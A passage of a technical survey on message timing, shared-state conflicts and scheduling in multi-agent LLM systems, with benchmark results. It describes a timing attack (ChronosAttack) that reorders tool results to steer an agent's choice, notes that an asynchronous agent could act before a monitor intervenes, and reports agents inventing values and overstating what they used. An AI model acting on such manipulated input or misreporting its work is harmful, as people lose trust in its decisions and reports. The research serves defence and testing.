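Unlike in Anthropic's research agent, the coordinator can send a correction to a running worker, and the user can open the worker's transcript and message the worker directly. A worker that is writing a response reads the message only after it finishes. Steering makes reruns harder because the instructions no longer all arrive at the start. A correction that reached T before it loaded the files might have had no effect a minute later, so the record must include when the correction arrived as well as its text.

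In Claude Code, the main conversation preserves the order in which notifications arrived, and each worker's transcript is in a separate file. A user can resume both after a restart. But finding out whether E saved before T loaded requires comparing two files, and Claude Code deletes workers' transcripts after 30 days by default.

Anthropic's changelog includes a timing bug in the product. Before version 2.1.304, a worker could lose its memory of its most recent work if the coordinator messaged or resumed it right after it finished. To a user, this would have looked like a careless mistake by the model, and an investigator who tried to reproduce it with a slower coordinator might not have seen the bug.

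Claude Code's agent teams, an experimental feature, loosen the order further. Teammates can message each other directly, and in Anthropic's description of the pattern they keep running and claim jobs from a shared queue. Timing then affects who does each job as well as when, since a worker that finishes early in one run may claim a job that went to another worker in a previous run. In Kimi K2.5's swarm, the model creates the workers and the workflow during the run, so two runs may not even contain the same components.

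Developers who want parallel work with a readable plan can use what Anthropic calls dynamic workflows, in which a script holds the plan and Claude doesn't decide turn by turn what comes next. An investigator can then compare what happened with the script's plan.

### Models that read while they reason

In the designs described so far, anything that arrives during a model call has to wait until the model has replied. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, AsyncLLM, that removes this restriction. It runs several streams of text from the same model at once, and a stream can read what another has written so far. In one example, one stream reasons about a problem while another reads the unfinished reasoning and summarizes it for the user.

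The system divides the model's working memory, which holds the internal results stored for every token the model has processed, into blocks. Each stream writes to its own block and reads a list of blocks that the developer chooses. The server gathers requests from all the streams in a shared queue and computes them in batches. New input, such as a correction from the user, also goes into a block, and a stream can use it while still reasoning.

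Yakushev and colleagues tested this on 34 monitoring tasks, in which an agent reads the log of a running computer system and has to detect a problem such as a memory leak. These are the results for the larger of two models:

| Agent | Correct answers | Share of log events before answering | Model steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes turns, answers at the end | 61.76% | 100% | 8,452 |
| Takes turns, may answer early | 47.06% | 58.71% | 6,641 |
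| Asynchronous | 55.88% | 55.49% | 3,837 |

The asynchronous agent solved 19 of 34 tasks, compared with 21 for the agent that read everything before answering and 16 for the one that could answer early. These differences are too small to show which is more accurate. The difference in speed is much clearer. The asynchronous agent used fewer than half as many steps as the agent that read everything, counting a step that produces tokens for two streams as one. All the agents needed an extra instruction telling them to ignore unrelated issues. Without it, the model fell behind the log and scored below 10%.

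Runs are hardest to investigate under this design. Yakushev and colleagues write that when streams update their blocks while reading each other's, the resulting memory is "not equivalent to any sequential inference". Suppose stream A produces its tenth token when stream B has produced four. The memory A stores for that token reflects those four tokens. If B had been a little faster, it would reflect seven, and A might continue differently. An investigator can't tell from the finished texts how many tokens B had produced by then.

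An investigator therefore cannot resend a single prompt to the model, which was the simplest check available for a closed call. A faithful record would have to include, for every token, how much of each of the other blocks was visible when the model generated it. Rounding adds to the problem because the streams share batches.

Yakushev and colleagues warn that an agent may carry out a harmful action before a slower monitoring stream can intervene. In a turn-based system, the designer can put the check before the action.

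| Design | What picks the next event | Where the choice is on record | What a crash can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator that waits | The coordinator's model, by grouping workers into sets | The coordinator's conversation | Work since the last checkpoint |
| Rounds (LangGraph, Agent Framework) | The graph and the results of the previous round | The graph and the state at each saved boundary | The unfinished round |
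| Actors (AutoGen's basic runtime) | Order of arrival in one queue | The log of sent and delivered messages | Waiting messages and unsaved agent state |
| Background workers (Claude Code) | Mostly the workers' finishing times | The main conversation and one file per worker | Steps not yet in a transcript |
| Streams with shared memory (AsyncLLM) | The server's scheduler, as it forms each batch | Only in a token-by-token log, if the developer keeps one | The shared memory, unless the developer saves it |

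## How the arrival order of results changes what agents do

When a framework handles results as they arrive, timing determines what an agent reads next. This matters to an investigator only if the agent would have acted differently had the results arrived in a different order. In ordinary distributed software, where programs on many machines coordinate by exchanging messages, one badly timed message can do a lot of damage.

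### Timing bugs in cloud systems

*TaxDC* (Leesatapornwongsa, Lukman and colleagues, 2016) examined 104 timing bugs from four widely used systems: the databases Cassandra and HBase, the data-processing system Hadoop MapReduce, and ZooKeeper, which other systems use to coordinate their machines. For each bug, it identified the smallest set of events whose order guarantees the failure. Badly timed messages alone triggered 64% of the bugs, badly timed crashes and restarts triggered 32%, and the remaining 4% needed both. A single badly timed event was enough to trigger 92% of the bugs.

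A doctoral thesis by Leesatapornwongsa, which contains the full study, describes a case from MapReduce. Machine A sends machine B an order to start a task. Soon afterwards, machine C sends B an order to kill that task, but the kill order arrives first. B has no such task yet, so it wrongly ignores the kill order. Leesatapornwongsa suspects that developers overlook such cases because they expect a direct message to arrive before one that depends on an intermediate step.

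This is an order violation, the type that caused 44% of the bugs. Another 20% were atomicity violations, in which a message arrives in the middle of an operation that should run without interruption. The earlier case, in which E saves version 2 between M's check of the folder and M's release command, has the same form.

These figures cover timing bugs only, so they don't show how common such bugs are. The sample also omits bugs that developers never fixed or never described clearly, and those may well be the complicated ones.

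Developers fixed only about a fifth of the message bugs by preventing the bad order. More often they changed the receiving program so that it retries, ignores or accepts the untimely message. In an agent system, the response to such a message depends largely on a language model's output. Usually no developer has written a rule for a test report that arrives after the code has changed.

### Success with asynchronous and batched delivery

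In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues published 200 tasks that test how well models handle events such as a late, outdated or repeated report from a worker. The tasks come from five existing benchmarks and include repairing software, operating desktop programs and negotiating purchases. Each task contains one target event, and there are 25 tasks for each of the eight kinds of event.

Natural arrival times are hard to reproduce, so a controller holds every finished result and releases it when the task reaches a preset point. In one task, the coordinator negotiates a purchase, and the controller releases an old offer only after the coordinator has saved a newer agreement for $42. If the task never reaches the preset point, the controller releases the result after a maximum time. The workers have separate workspaces, so they can't conflict over shared files.

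Nine agents attempted every task three times in each delivery mode, for 10,800 runs in all. Within each agent, the coordinator and the workers used the same model.

| Agent | Success, batched (%) | Success, asynchronous (%) | Response score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.3 | 38.2 | 45.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41.3 | 38.8 | 39.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.2 | 34.3 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.7 | 34.7 | 30.6 |
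| GLM5.3 Flash | 25.5 | 20.8 | 33.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 21.3 | 18.7 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 19.7 | 17.0 | 29.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash High | 18.3 | 12.3 | 19.2 |
| Mean | 29.7 | 26.0 | 32.6 |

On average, agents solved 26.0% of tasks with asynchronous delivery and 29.7% with batched delivery. All nine did worse with asynchronous delivery, by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points. With 600 runs per agent in each mode, chance alone could easily shift one agent's difference by two or three points, so the smaller drops mean little individually. But if delivery made no difference, nine drops out of nine would be about as likely as nine heads in a row, or 1 in 512. (The agents faced the same tasks and the same controller, so the nine results aren't fully independent.)

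The workers ran again for each mode, so the reports a coordinator received could differ in content as well as timing. This adds noise, though it shouldn't by itself favor batched delivery. A cleaner experiment would store the workers' reports once and deliver the same text in both modes.

A bigger limitation for the question of order is that an asynchronous coordinator can also act before all the results arrive. In a scheduling task, a coordinator running on Qwen3.5 27B read a validation report while another worker still held the second set of plans. It gave its final answer, the system shut down, and the plans never arrived. In a database recovery task, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5 opened the database before any worker had reported, then built the missing records from assumptions. They produced all 11 records, but one had the value 100 instead of 150. With batched delivery, both models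 decoded the encrypted log first and got the value right.

Zeng and colleagues don't claim that asynchronous delivery caused these failures. If it did, it did so by letting coordinators act early, and putting the reports in a better order would not have helped. The 3.7-point average drop therefore measures everything that changes when a coordinator stops waiting. With asynchronous delivery, coordinators also used more tokens in all nine agents, and twice as many in GPT-5.6 Terra.

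### Outdated, repeated and missing reports

A coordinator can handle a late report well and still fail the task for another reason, or handle it badly and get away with it. Zeng and colleagues therefore score the response separately. For each target event, they specify in advance what the coordinator must change, leave alone, avoid and check again, as well as the result it must reach. With P as the average score on the applicable process requirements and Q as the score for the result, both between 0 and 1, the response score is

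100 × (P + Q) / 2

In one run, a late report introduced speed and memory requirements for a research proposal. The coordinator added them and kept the original goals, but never checked the revised proposal. The task had no prohibitions, so P averages only those three actions, giving (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3. The final proposal met every requirement, so Q = 1 and the score was 83.3.

The agents' averages ranged from 19.2 to 45.1. Scripted responses written for each event scored 96.4 to 98.8, so the requirements are achievable. Zeng and colleagues also had three of the models continue without seeing the report. These continuations scored above zero, at 3.7 to 16.1, because an agent that ignores a report may still leave valid work intact.

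Agents scored lowest on repeated reports (8.6 on average) and failed workers (12.2). A repeated report contains nothing new, so the coordinator should not redo the work. When a worker fails, the coordinator should replace that worker's part and keep the rest. The low averages probably exaggerate the difficulty, because a run scores zero if the coordinator finishes before the target report arrives, and a repeat can only arrive after the original.

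The last report to arrive is also not always the most current. In a task to fix a security flaw in Bottle, a tool for building websites, a worker reported that it had rewritten the code's revision history. A second worker's report that a patch had passed its tests arrived later but referred to revisions from before the rewrite. The report was outdated, like T's "passed", but it named the revisions tested. The coordinator ran its own check on the current code, and an investigator can see from the revision numbers why that was necessary.

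Repeated reports are harder to investigate. In one run, the coordinator rejected a result, later accepted it, and then recorded a second acceptance after a copy arrived. Only the controller's log labels the copy as a replay. An investigator who had only the coordinator's conversation couldn't easily tell whether the worker had reported twice or the system had delivered one report twice.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether better instructions would help by telling three of the agents to rebuild their remaining plan after every result. Response scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points, while the number of model calls rose by 7.5% to 10.2%. They don't report whether the agents rebuilt their plans, so the gain may be small partly because the agents ignored the instruction.

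A single agent faces a related problem when its tools are slow. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models two or three unrelated tasks at once, in 712 combinations, and delayed each tool's result so that the model could work on another task while waiting. The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 67.14% of the individual tasks but only 38.06% of the combinations. Weaker models often made the next call in a task before the result it depended on had arrived, sometimes with invented values. An investigator can often spot an invented value in a log because it doesn't appear in any earlier message or tool result.

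Longer delays usually lowered scores. When Shi and colleagues set every delay to two turns of the conversation, 10 of the 12 models they retested scored lower than in the main test. GPT-4.1 fell to 26.40%, but Qwen-Max rose from 25.56% to 30.76%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

### The same evidence in a different order

*ChronosAttack* (Vashagh, 2026) compares the same evidence in two different orders, which neither benchmark does. It describes an attack in which someone who controls a message queue delays genuine tool results by a fraction of a second without changing their content. The paper also measures order sensitivity, the extent to which an agent's decision depends on the order of its evidence.

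In one test, an agent chooses among three cloud backup providers, A, B and C, using three tool results about reliability, risk and cost. The reliability result normally arrives first, but a 136-millisecond delay puts it last. In the other test, the agent chooses a shipping company, and a 66-millisecond delay swaps the first two of three results. The agent is prompted to weigh all the evidence together and not to treat position as a sign of importance.

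Vashagh ran each test in two ways. In the first, the agent read one result at a time and revised a provisional choice as it went, with 30 runs per order. In the second, it received all three results in a single call, with 10 runs per order. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model chose A, first in the normal order and then in the changed one.

| Model | Backup, one at a time | Backup, single call | Shipping, one at a time | Shipping, single call |
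|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 → 83.3 | 10 → 60 | 10 → 66.7 | 0 → 20 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 → 6.7 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 80 | 60 → 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7 → 13.3 | 0 → 50 | 13.3 → 20 | 0 → 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.7 → 93.3 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Reading one result at a time, GPT-5.6 Sol never chose backup provider A when results arrived in the normal order, but chose it in 83.3% of runs when the order was changed. Gemini's rate fell from 100% to 6.7%, and DeepSeek's barely changed.

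Small differences in the table may be chance. When Vashagh tested Claude's backup choice in the normal order again, using 15 runs, A's share was 26.7% instead of 46.7%. But chance can't account for shifts of 80 or 90 percentage points. Reordering the backup results changed the choices of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini far more than repeating the run in the same order did, which is direct evidence that timing can affect a model's choice more than its own randomness does.

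More reordering did not always have a larger effect. In a separate set of shipping runs, GPT-5.6 Sol chose A in 6.7% of runs with the normal order, 86.7% after one swap of neighboring results and 60% after two. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent will tolerate a little reordering just because it tolerates a lot.

The test covers only two decisions, with three pieces of evidence for each. Vashagh used GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the changed orders and then tried the same orders on the other models, so the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol probably overstate the effect of an accidental delay. Order presumably matters less when one option is clearly best, but the experiment doesn't vary how close the options are. It shows that the effect can be very large, but not how often it occurs in real work.

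### Why a barrier helps, and what it hides

A barrier removes the effect of timing only if the software also presents the results in an order that does not depend on when they arrived, such as a fixed order of tools.

Vashagh tested a barrier that always gave agents the results in the normal order. With the barrier, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude never chose A in 15 runs of each test. Gemini always chose A, and DeepSeek chose it in 20% of backup runs and 26.7% of shipping runs. An attacker or a slow network could no longer influence these choices by delaying a result.

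Fixing the order in advance helps an investigator, because a rerun puts the same pieces of evidence in the same places. But the model may be just as sensitive to order as before, and the developer may have chosen the order without knowing that the choice matters.

The effect is clearest in the single-call runs, where all the evidence was available at once and only the order of the text differed. Changing the order took Claude from choosing backup provider A in 0 of 10 runs to choosing it in all 10. DeepSeek, which had looked stable when it read one result at a time, went from 0 to 5. Frameworks that run in rounds and merge results in a fixed order can have the same hidden dependence on order.

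Trying every order reveals whether a choice depends on the order. Vashagh ran all six orders of the three results and accepted a choice only if at least four orders led to it. In the backup test, Claude's answers split three to three between A and B in all ten trials, so the procedure never accepted either. In the shipping test, Gemini picked A every time with the barrier, but in eight of ten trials at least four of the six orders led it to pick the same other company. The barrier made the answer consistent by fixing one order, but that order gave an untypical result.

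If different orders lead to different outcomes, the developer knows to call in a person or gather more evidence. A barrier alone doesn't provide this warning. But five results already have 120 possible orders and ten have 3,628,800, so with more than a handful of results a developer can only try a sample.

### Changing the schedule on purpose

The same idea works for whole runs. If T usually takes two minutes and E takes ten, E will almost never report first in ordinary tests, and a fault that occurs only in this order will stay hidden until T is unusually slow in production. A tester can instead control the schedule and try unusual orders.

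Picking the next component by coin toss at every step can work badly because some orderings rarely occur. If one worker must complete 20 steps before another takes its first, a fair coin would have to pick the first worker 20 times in a row, which happens about once in a million runs.

*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) presented a better method for programs with several threads. It relies on a bug's depth d, the smallest number of ordering constraints enough to trigger the bug. T's outdated report has depth 1, because T only has to load the files before E saves. The wrong release despite M's version check has depth 2, because M must check the folder before E saves, and E must save before M's release command runs.

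For a program with n threads and at most k steps, the method works as follows:

1. Give the threads random priorities.
2. Choose d − 1 of the k steps at random as change points.
3. At every step, run only the thread with the highest priority among those that aren't waiting for something. At a change point, move the running thread below all the threads that still have their original priority.

Burckhardt and colleagues prove that each run triggers a given bug of depth d with a probability of at least

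1 / (n × k^(d−1))

A bug of depth 1 occurs if the thread that must act late gets the lowest priority, which happens with probability 1/n. Each further constraint requires a priority change at the right step, and a random choice among k steps picks that step with probability 1/k.

If M and three workers count as four threads (n = 4) and a run has 50 steps (k = 50), the chance of triggering the bug, which has depth d = 2, is at least 1/(4 × 50) = 1/200 per run. For depth 1 it is at least 1/4, and for depth 3 at least 1/10,000. A chance of 1 in 200 is high given that four threads and 50 steps allow up to 4⁵⁰ schedules, or about 10³⁰. It is this high because the order of most steps doesn't affect the bug. In TaxDC, a single untimely event triggered 92% of the timing bugs, which suggests that the order of most steps is also irrelevant to many real ones.

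Repeated runs raise the chance of triggering the bug at least once. At 1/200 per run, that chance is 1 − (199/200)ʳ after r runs, or about 63% after 200 runs and 95% after 600. Docs.rs' *shuttle 0.8.1*, the published code of a testing tool, includes a test based on the same calculation. With two threads, 20 steps and a bug of depth 2, the chance is above 99.9% after 300 runs.

In real programs, the method often triggers bugs at a much higher rate than the guarantee. For a bug in the compression program Pbzip2, Burckhardt and colleagues could guarantee only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering it per run. The method triggered it in 70% of a million runs, while a million ordinary runs under heavy load never did.

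### Random replies weaken the guarantee

The proof treats the schedule as a complete description of the program's state. Two runs with the same input and schedule do exactly the same things, and a bug is a set of bad schedules. This assumption doesn't hold for agents. M may receive the reports in the harmful order and release the wrong version in one run, then receive them in the same order and ask for a new test in the next, so a tester can run the harmful schedule without seeing the bug.

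If M makes the mistake with probability at least q whenever the harmful order occurs, the guaranteed minimum chance per run falls from 1/200 to q/200. If q is 0.1, that minimum is 1/2,000, and it takes about 6,000 runs instead of 600 to have a 95% chance of triggering the mistake at least once. At five minutes per run, that is 500 hours instead of 50.

The model's replies often change the steps, but even this calculation assumes they don't. Burckhardt and colleagues' tool uses the number of steps in one run as its estimate for the next, which works well only if successive runs are similar.

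Failures are also harder to interpret. If one schedule fails and another succeeds, the reason may be the order or that the model sampled a different reply. The tester has to repeat each order many times and compare failure rates, as Vashagh did. A deterministic server of the kind described earlier would help a great deal. If the tools' results are also fixed, the schedule again determines every prompt and reply, so the original guarantee applies.

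Testing the coordinator alone takes less compute. A developer can store the reports from three workers and deliver them in all six orders, 30 times each, which takes 180 coordinator runs without rerunning the workers. This measures the coordinator's sensitivity to order, but it can't find a race between T and E over the folder, because neither of them is running.

All these tests need a way to recognize a failure. Nearly half of the bugs in the TaxDC study initially produced no explicit error, and *[Paper review] TaxDC* (2016), a blog post about the study, highlights its warning that even sophisticated tools are ineffective without an accurate specification of what the software should do. Comparing version numbers, as suggested earlier, would be enough for M. A research summary compiled from several workers' findings rarely has such a check, so a tester could run the harmful schedule without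 noticing that the summary was worse.

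## Conflicts when agents read and write shared state

The race between T and E is a conflict over shared state, in this case a folder. Database designers have been naming such conflicts and developing remedies for them since the 1970s. The names apply easily to agents, but the remedies fit less well because an agent takes far longer to finish a task than a database takes to finish a transaction.

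### Three kinds of conflict

A stale read occurs when an agent acts on a value that another agent has since changed. T's report is based on a stale read because it describes version 1 but was delivered after E saved version 2.

A lost update needs two writers. Suppose that E and another worker, F, edit the same file, which is at version 7, and that each save replaces the whole file:

1. E reads version 7 and starts to clean up one function.
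2. F reads version 7 and starts to fix a bug in another function.
3. E saves version 8, which contains the cleanup.
4. F saves version 9, which is version 7 plus the bug fix.

If one worker overwrites another's cleanup, the cleanup is lost without an error message, and both workers report success. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) had four agents write to the same item in each of ten rounds, with nothing to stop them from overwriting each other. The setup guaranteed that only one contribution per round would survive, so 10 of the 40 remained.

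An inconsistent result is a final state that the agents could not have produced by working one after the other, in any order. *CoAgent* describes an example from a live cluster where a faulty update had left three services running a bad version of their software. Agent A was assigned to find and repair them, and agent B to set up a "canary", a trial copy of one service that would later receive a small share of the traffic. A listed the services before the canary existed. B then copied the bad version into the canary, and A repaired only the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad version. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired version, and in the reverse order A would have found the canary and repaired it too.

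The conflict came from what A and B read, as they never wrote to the same object. Developers often try to prevent conflicts by giving each agent its own files to edit, but that would not have helped here.

### Why slow thinking makes conflicts likely

Suppose that other agents commit changes (save them for everyone to see) to the things an agent has read, at random moments and at an average rate λ. If the agent thinks for a time w between reading and acting, the chance that nothing changes in the meantime is e^(−λw). The chance that it acts on stale state is therefore

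1 − e^(−λw)

If there is one commit every ten minutes on average and an agent thinks for five minutes, λw = 0.5 and the chance of at least one commit during that time is about 39%. At the same commit rate, the chance is about 0.002% for a database transaction that takes 10 milliseconds.

If five other agents each commit once every ten minutes, the chance that an agent's information goes stale during five minutes of thinking rises to 92%. Agents also often search whole code repositories or list every service in a cluster, so more of the other agents' commits touch something they have read. Many of those changes are harmless, such as a new line in a log file, so the formula gives the chance of stale information, not the chance of a mistake. A faster model that halves the thinking time in the first example cuts the chance of stale information from 39% to 22%.

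### Locks

With locks, an agent reserves a file before using it, and others have to wait. Usually several agents may hold a read lock on a file at once, but a write lock excludes everyone else. In the standard scheme, agents keep their locks until they finish.

E and F can deadlock if both take a read lock on version 7 and then try to save. Each needs a write lock but cannot get one until the other releases its read lock. The system can only resolve this by stopping one worker and discarding its work. If each worker takes the write lock at the start, there is no deadlock, but F has to wait for the minutes E spends working. Locking single functions instead of whole files would let both work at once but would require more bookkeeping.

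In *CoAgent*'s tests on tasks that were bound to conflict, locks led to 0.81 deadlocks per run, and the agents were only 4% faster than when they took turns. Locks do help investigators, though, because the order in which the system granted them shows which agent used each locked item first.

### Version checks at the moment of saving

The opposite approach lets agents work without waiting and checks for conflicts when they save. If F tries to save a change based on version 7 when the file is already at version 8, the system rejects the save, and F has to read the file again and redo the work.

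This prevents the lost update but not a stale read of something else, because a settings file that F relied on may have changed while F's own file has not. S-Bus, a server between agents and their shared data, detects these stale reads too. It logs the name and version of each item an agent fetches, so agents don't have to declare what they read. When an agent saves, the server compares the logged versions with the current ones and rejects the save if any other item the agent fetched has changed.

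In Khan's example, four agents are fixing a bug in Django, a tool for building websites. Two of them read version 3 of a shared description, which lists PostgreSQL as the project's database. A third agent then switches the project to SQLite in version 4. Without the check, the first two save a migration script and test data for the wrong database. The check makes the server reject both saves, so the two agents read version 4 and start over.

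In one experiment, four agents each designed one part of a data-processing system and read the other three parts. Without the check, 590 of 639 commits (92.3%) relied on an outdated version, compared with none of 638 with the check. The zero shows only that the server followed its rule, and the 92.3% comes from a setup in which the agents constantly changed parts that depended on each other. Khan didn't measure whether relying on outdated versions made the designs worse. The check led to 14 to 16 rejections per trial, or almost one for every accepted commit.

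Agents need more attempts when many of them write to the same item. If each attempt fails independently with probability s, an agent succeeds within K attempts with probability 1 − sᴷ. When 16 agents wrote to one item, Khan measured s = 0.856. At that rate, an agent has about a 54% chance of succeeding within five attempts and needs about 20 for a 95% chance. Rejecting every conflicting action removes order effects but can leave most agents stuck, as a later section describes.

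The check can also make the final text worse. In 180 trials where agents wrote to a single shared text, a language model judged the final text contradictory in 100% of cases with the check and 85.6% without it. The check preserved every contribution, including contradictory ones, whereas without it, overwriting accidentally removed some of the contradictions.

Estimates of the overhead of redoing work differ widely. In *CoAgent*'s tests, version checks used 1.83 times as many tokens as taking turns and were slightly slower. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) found only about 8% more tokens on one workload and no clear increase on the others, while locks cost up to 1.6 times as much with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. One likely reason is that *CoAgent*'s version redoes more work after a conflict. It restarts an agent's whole task, while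 an operation in Khan's model is a single round of reading, thinking and writing.

### Separate copies

E and F could also work in separate copies of the program and merge them at the end. The merging tool compares both copies with version 7 and keeps both changes because they affect different lines.

A position paper on concurrency by Yang and colleagues cites results for CAID, a system that gives each programming agent its own copy of the code and checks the work when merging. On one test, CAID scored 63.3%, while agents sharing a workspace scored 55.5%, lower than the 57.2% scored by a single agent.

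A merging tool detects only overlapping lines, so it would miss the renamed function from the earlier example if the two agents had edited different files. Someone therefore has to test the merged version, a step that M skipped. *CoAgent* adds that a language model reviewing the merge often can't tell from the code alone why each author made a change. It also isn't possible to copy a live cluster or a production database for each agent and merge the copies afterwards.

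For programs kept in Git, the usual version-control tool, the history shows which version each copy started from. An investigator can see which files were available to E and F, but not which ones they read.

### Letting the agent judge the conflict

Unlike a database transaction, an agent can work out whether a change to shared state matters to its task and which of its own steps to redo. CoAgent, published in June 2026, relies on this ability. It fixes an order at the start, say agent A before agent B, lets both run at once, and aims to produce the result they would have produced running one at a time in that order.

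1. Every tool declares which objects it reads and writes.
2. A read returns the value that belongs to the agent's place in the order, as far as it exists yet. B sees A's changes, but A doesn't see B's.
3. A write takes effect immediately. Each tool comes with a prepared way to undo it, so the system can reverse and reapply writes that arrive in the wrong order.
4. If A changes something that B has already read, the system adds a notice to B's context. B decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected steps.

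Actions that nobody can undo, such as payments, have to wait until all earlier agents have finished.

Notices of changes go only from earlier agents to later ones. Suppose one agent sets x to half of y while another sets y to half of x. If each were notified of the other's changes, every correction would trigger another, and they would never stop. With a fixed order, the second agent corrects its value only once.

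In the canary case, A's repair took effect after 15.7 seconds, and the system notified B. B checked the service again, saw that only the canary's software version was wrong, and fixed it with one command, 6.4 seconds after A's repair. B kept the rest of its work.

*CoAgent* compares five methods on ten pairs of conflicting tasks, with ten runs per pair:

| Method | Speed relative to taking turns | Time in canary case (seconds) | Main problem across the ten pairs |
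|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 1 | 50.2 | Slow |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | 31.8 | Only 13% of runs ended correctly |
| Locks | 1.04 | 53.1 | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Version check and restart | 0.93 | 63.7 | 0.95 restarts per run |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 | Agent misjudged a notice in 5 of 100 runs |

CoAgent used 1.15 times as many tokens as having the agents take turns. The researchers used one inexpensive model and built all the conflicts by hand, so the results show how the methods handle conflicts but not how often conflicts arise. The paper's proof that the result matches the fixed order assumes that agents judge every notice correctly. In the five failed runs, agents misjudged notices, which turned a timing problem into an error of judgment. An investigator would find the notice in the agent's context and could see that the agent knew about the change and dismissed it.

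The system depends on declared reads and writes, so agents cannot use the command line freely. A second agent, which can read the cluster but not change it, builds new tools on request. The restricted agent solved 63 of 71 cluster-repair tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with free use of the command line, apparently because the growing list of tools served as a checklist of things to inspect.

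### How common are these conflicts?

In a table, Yang and colleagues relabel failure categories from two studies by other researchers as concurrency failures. Silo-Bench, a test of coordination between agents, attributes 37.2% of failures to agents submitting too early and 29.9% to agents not reaching agreement. Yang and colleagues trace the first group to missing barriers and the second to conflicting states. The MAST taxonomy classifies 36.9% of failures as misalignment between agents, which Yang and colleagues attribute to stale reads and inconsistent state.

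Khan takes the opposite view of what appears to be the same taxonomy, describing misalignment between agents as a failure of thinking or coordination, and concurrency failures as "largely absent" from such lists. The category's name can't settle the disagreement, because an agent that ignored another agent's correction and one that received it too late would both look misaligned. Only the timing of the messages would distinguish the two cases.

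Khan attributes the absence to current tests, which rarely make agents compete for shared state. If so, the taxonomies can't show whether conflicts are rare or common in products where many workers share a folder, which weakens the position paper's table.

A better test is to remove the conflicts and see how many failures go away. The CAID figures come closest to such a test. Agents in a shared workspace fell 44.5 points short of a perfect score, and giving them separate copies recovered 7.8 of those points. Some of that gain may come from the checks at merging, which can also catch ordinary mistakes. A single agent, which can't conflict with others, fell 42.8 points short. Conflicts lowered scores on this test, but most of the shortfall probably had other causes.

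*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) started with 22,848 closed problem reports from developers across 21 projects, including AutoGen and CrewAI. A language model and then a human reviewer narrowed these down to 944 about multi-agent problems.

Three of their types resemble the conflicts described here. "State inconsistency" accounts for 36 reports. "Concurrency issue" covers cases such as events from parallel agents getting mixed up, and "state loss" includes a case in which contributions from parallel agents were missing from the final state. These last two are not among the two largest types in their categories, so there can be at most 40 concurrency issues and 36 cases of state loss. The three types therefore make up at most 112 of the 944 reports, or about 12%, and some of these may not be races.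 Problems with handing tasks from one agent to another were more common than any of the three, with 62 reports.

This is a share of complaints, and a fault that affects thousands of runs may produce only one. Conflicts are also likely to be underreported because a lost update gives no error message, and the user may never notice it or may blame the model. Rehman and colleagues found that 27 of 128 unsolved problems were hard to reproduce. Races would be expected to behave this way, but other faults can too. Most of the projects are frameworks, so the reports also provide little information about conflicts in the applications built with them.

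Khan's experiments produced stale reads in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three workloads, but Khan designed the two extremes to produce those results. Khan also reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own test, so such conflicts do occur in published software. None of these works measures how often they occur in ordinary use.

### What the log has to contain

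Suppose an investigator wants to know what happened to E's cleanup, but the log records only what each worker saved. It shows that E wrote version 8 and F then wrote version 9, but it would show the same thing if F had read version 8 and built on it. To reveal the conflict, the log must also record which version each worker read. It would then show that F read version 7 before writing version 9, and so never saw version 8.

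Khan's detector makes this rule precise. For an agent i that reads an item and later commits work based on it, and another agent j that writes to the same item, the detector reports a stale read if

time of i's read < time of j's write < time of i's commit

and the value that i read differs from the value that j wrote. Times here are positions in the log, so the rule doesn't depend on the machines' clocks. In the numbered example, F read at step 2, E wrote at step 3 and F committed at step 4. Khan used a program-verification tool to prove that the detector finds every such case in a log and reports nothing else.

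For every action, the log therefore needs to record who acted, what they had read and its version or content, what they wrote, and where the read and the write fall in the sequence. Most systems can record writes fairly easily because something visible changes, but reads are harder to record. In a test of 8,400 agent steps, Khan found that only 26.1% of references to shared items came with a fetch in the same step. For the rest, the agent relied on something already in its conversation. A log that links each action only to the reads just before it would miss most of what the agent relied on, so S-Bus keeps an agent's earlier fetches on record for the whole session.

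Agents' own reports are not a reliable record of what they used. When Khan had agents list the items they had used at each step, a human checker found that 49% of the listed uses were overstated. The figure was 32% when a language model did the checking.

Even a complete log shows only that an agent worked from outdated information, not whether this changed what it did. Khan tested how often a flagged mismatch changed the agent's decision and found rates ranging from 0% for an agent that produced its work independently to 100% for an agent whose job, like T's, was to assess something.

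## Message timing faults in robotics and automotive middleware

Experiments on language-model agents rarely separate the effects of timing from those of the model. This is easier in robots and driver-assistance systems, which also consist of components that run at the same time and exchange messages. Most of these components are conventional programs that return the same output for the same input, so if the system behaves differently on identical input, timing is a likely cause.

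### How robots pass messages

Middleware is software that carries messages between components. Many robots use Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), in which components (nodes) publish messages on named channels (topics). Every node that subscribes to a topic receives the messages on it, as in Anthropic's message bus for agents. The sender needs no list of receivers, so developers can add or replace a node without changing the others.

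When a message arrives, ROS 2 runs a function that the developer wrote for it, known as a callback. Timers also trigger callbacks, for example every 100 milliseconds. Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, identify three sources of nondeterminism in this design:

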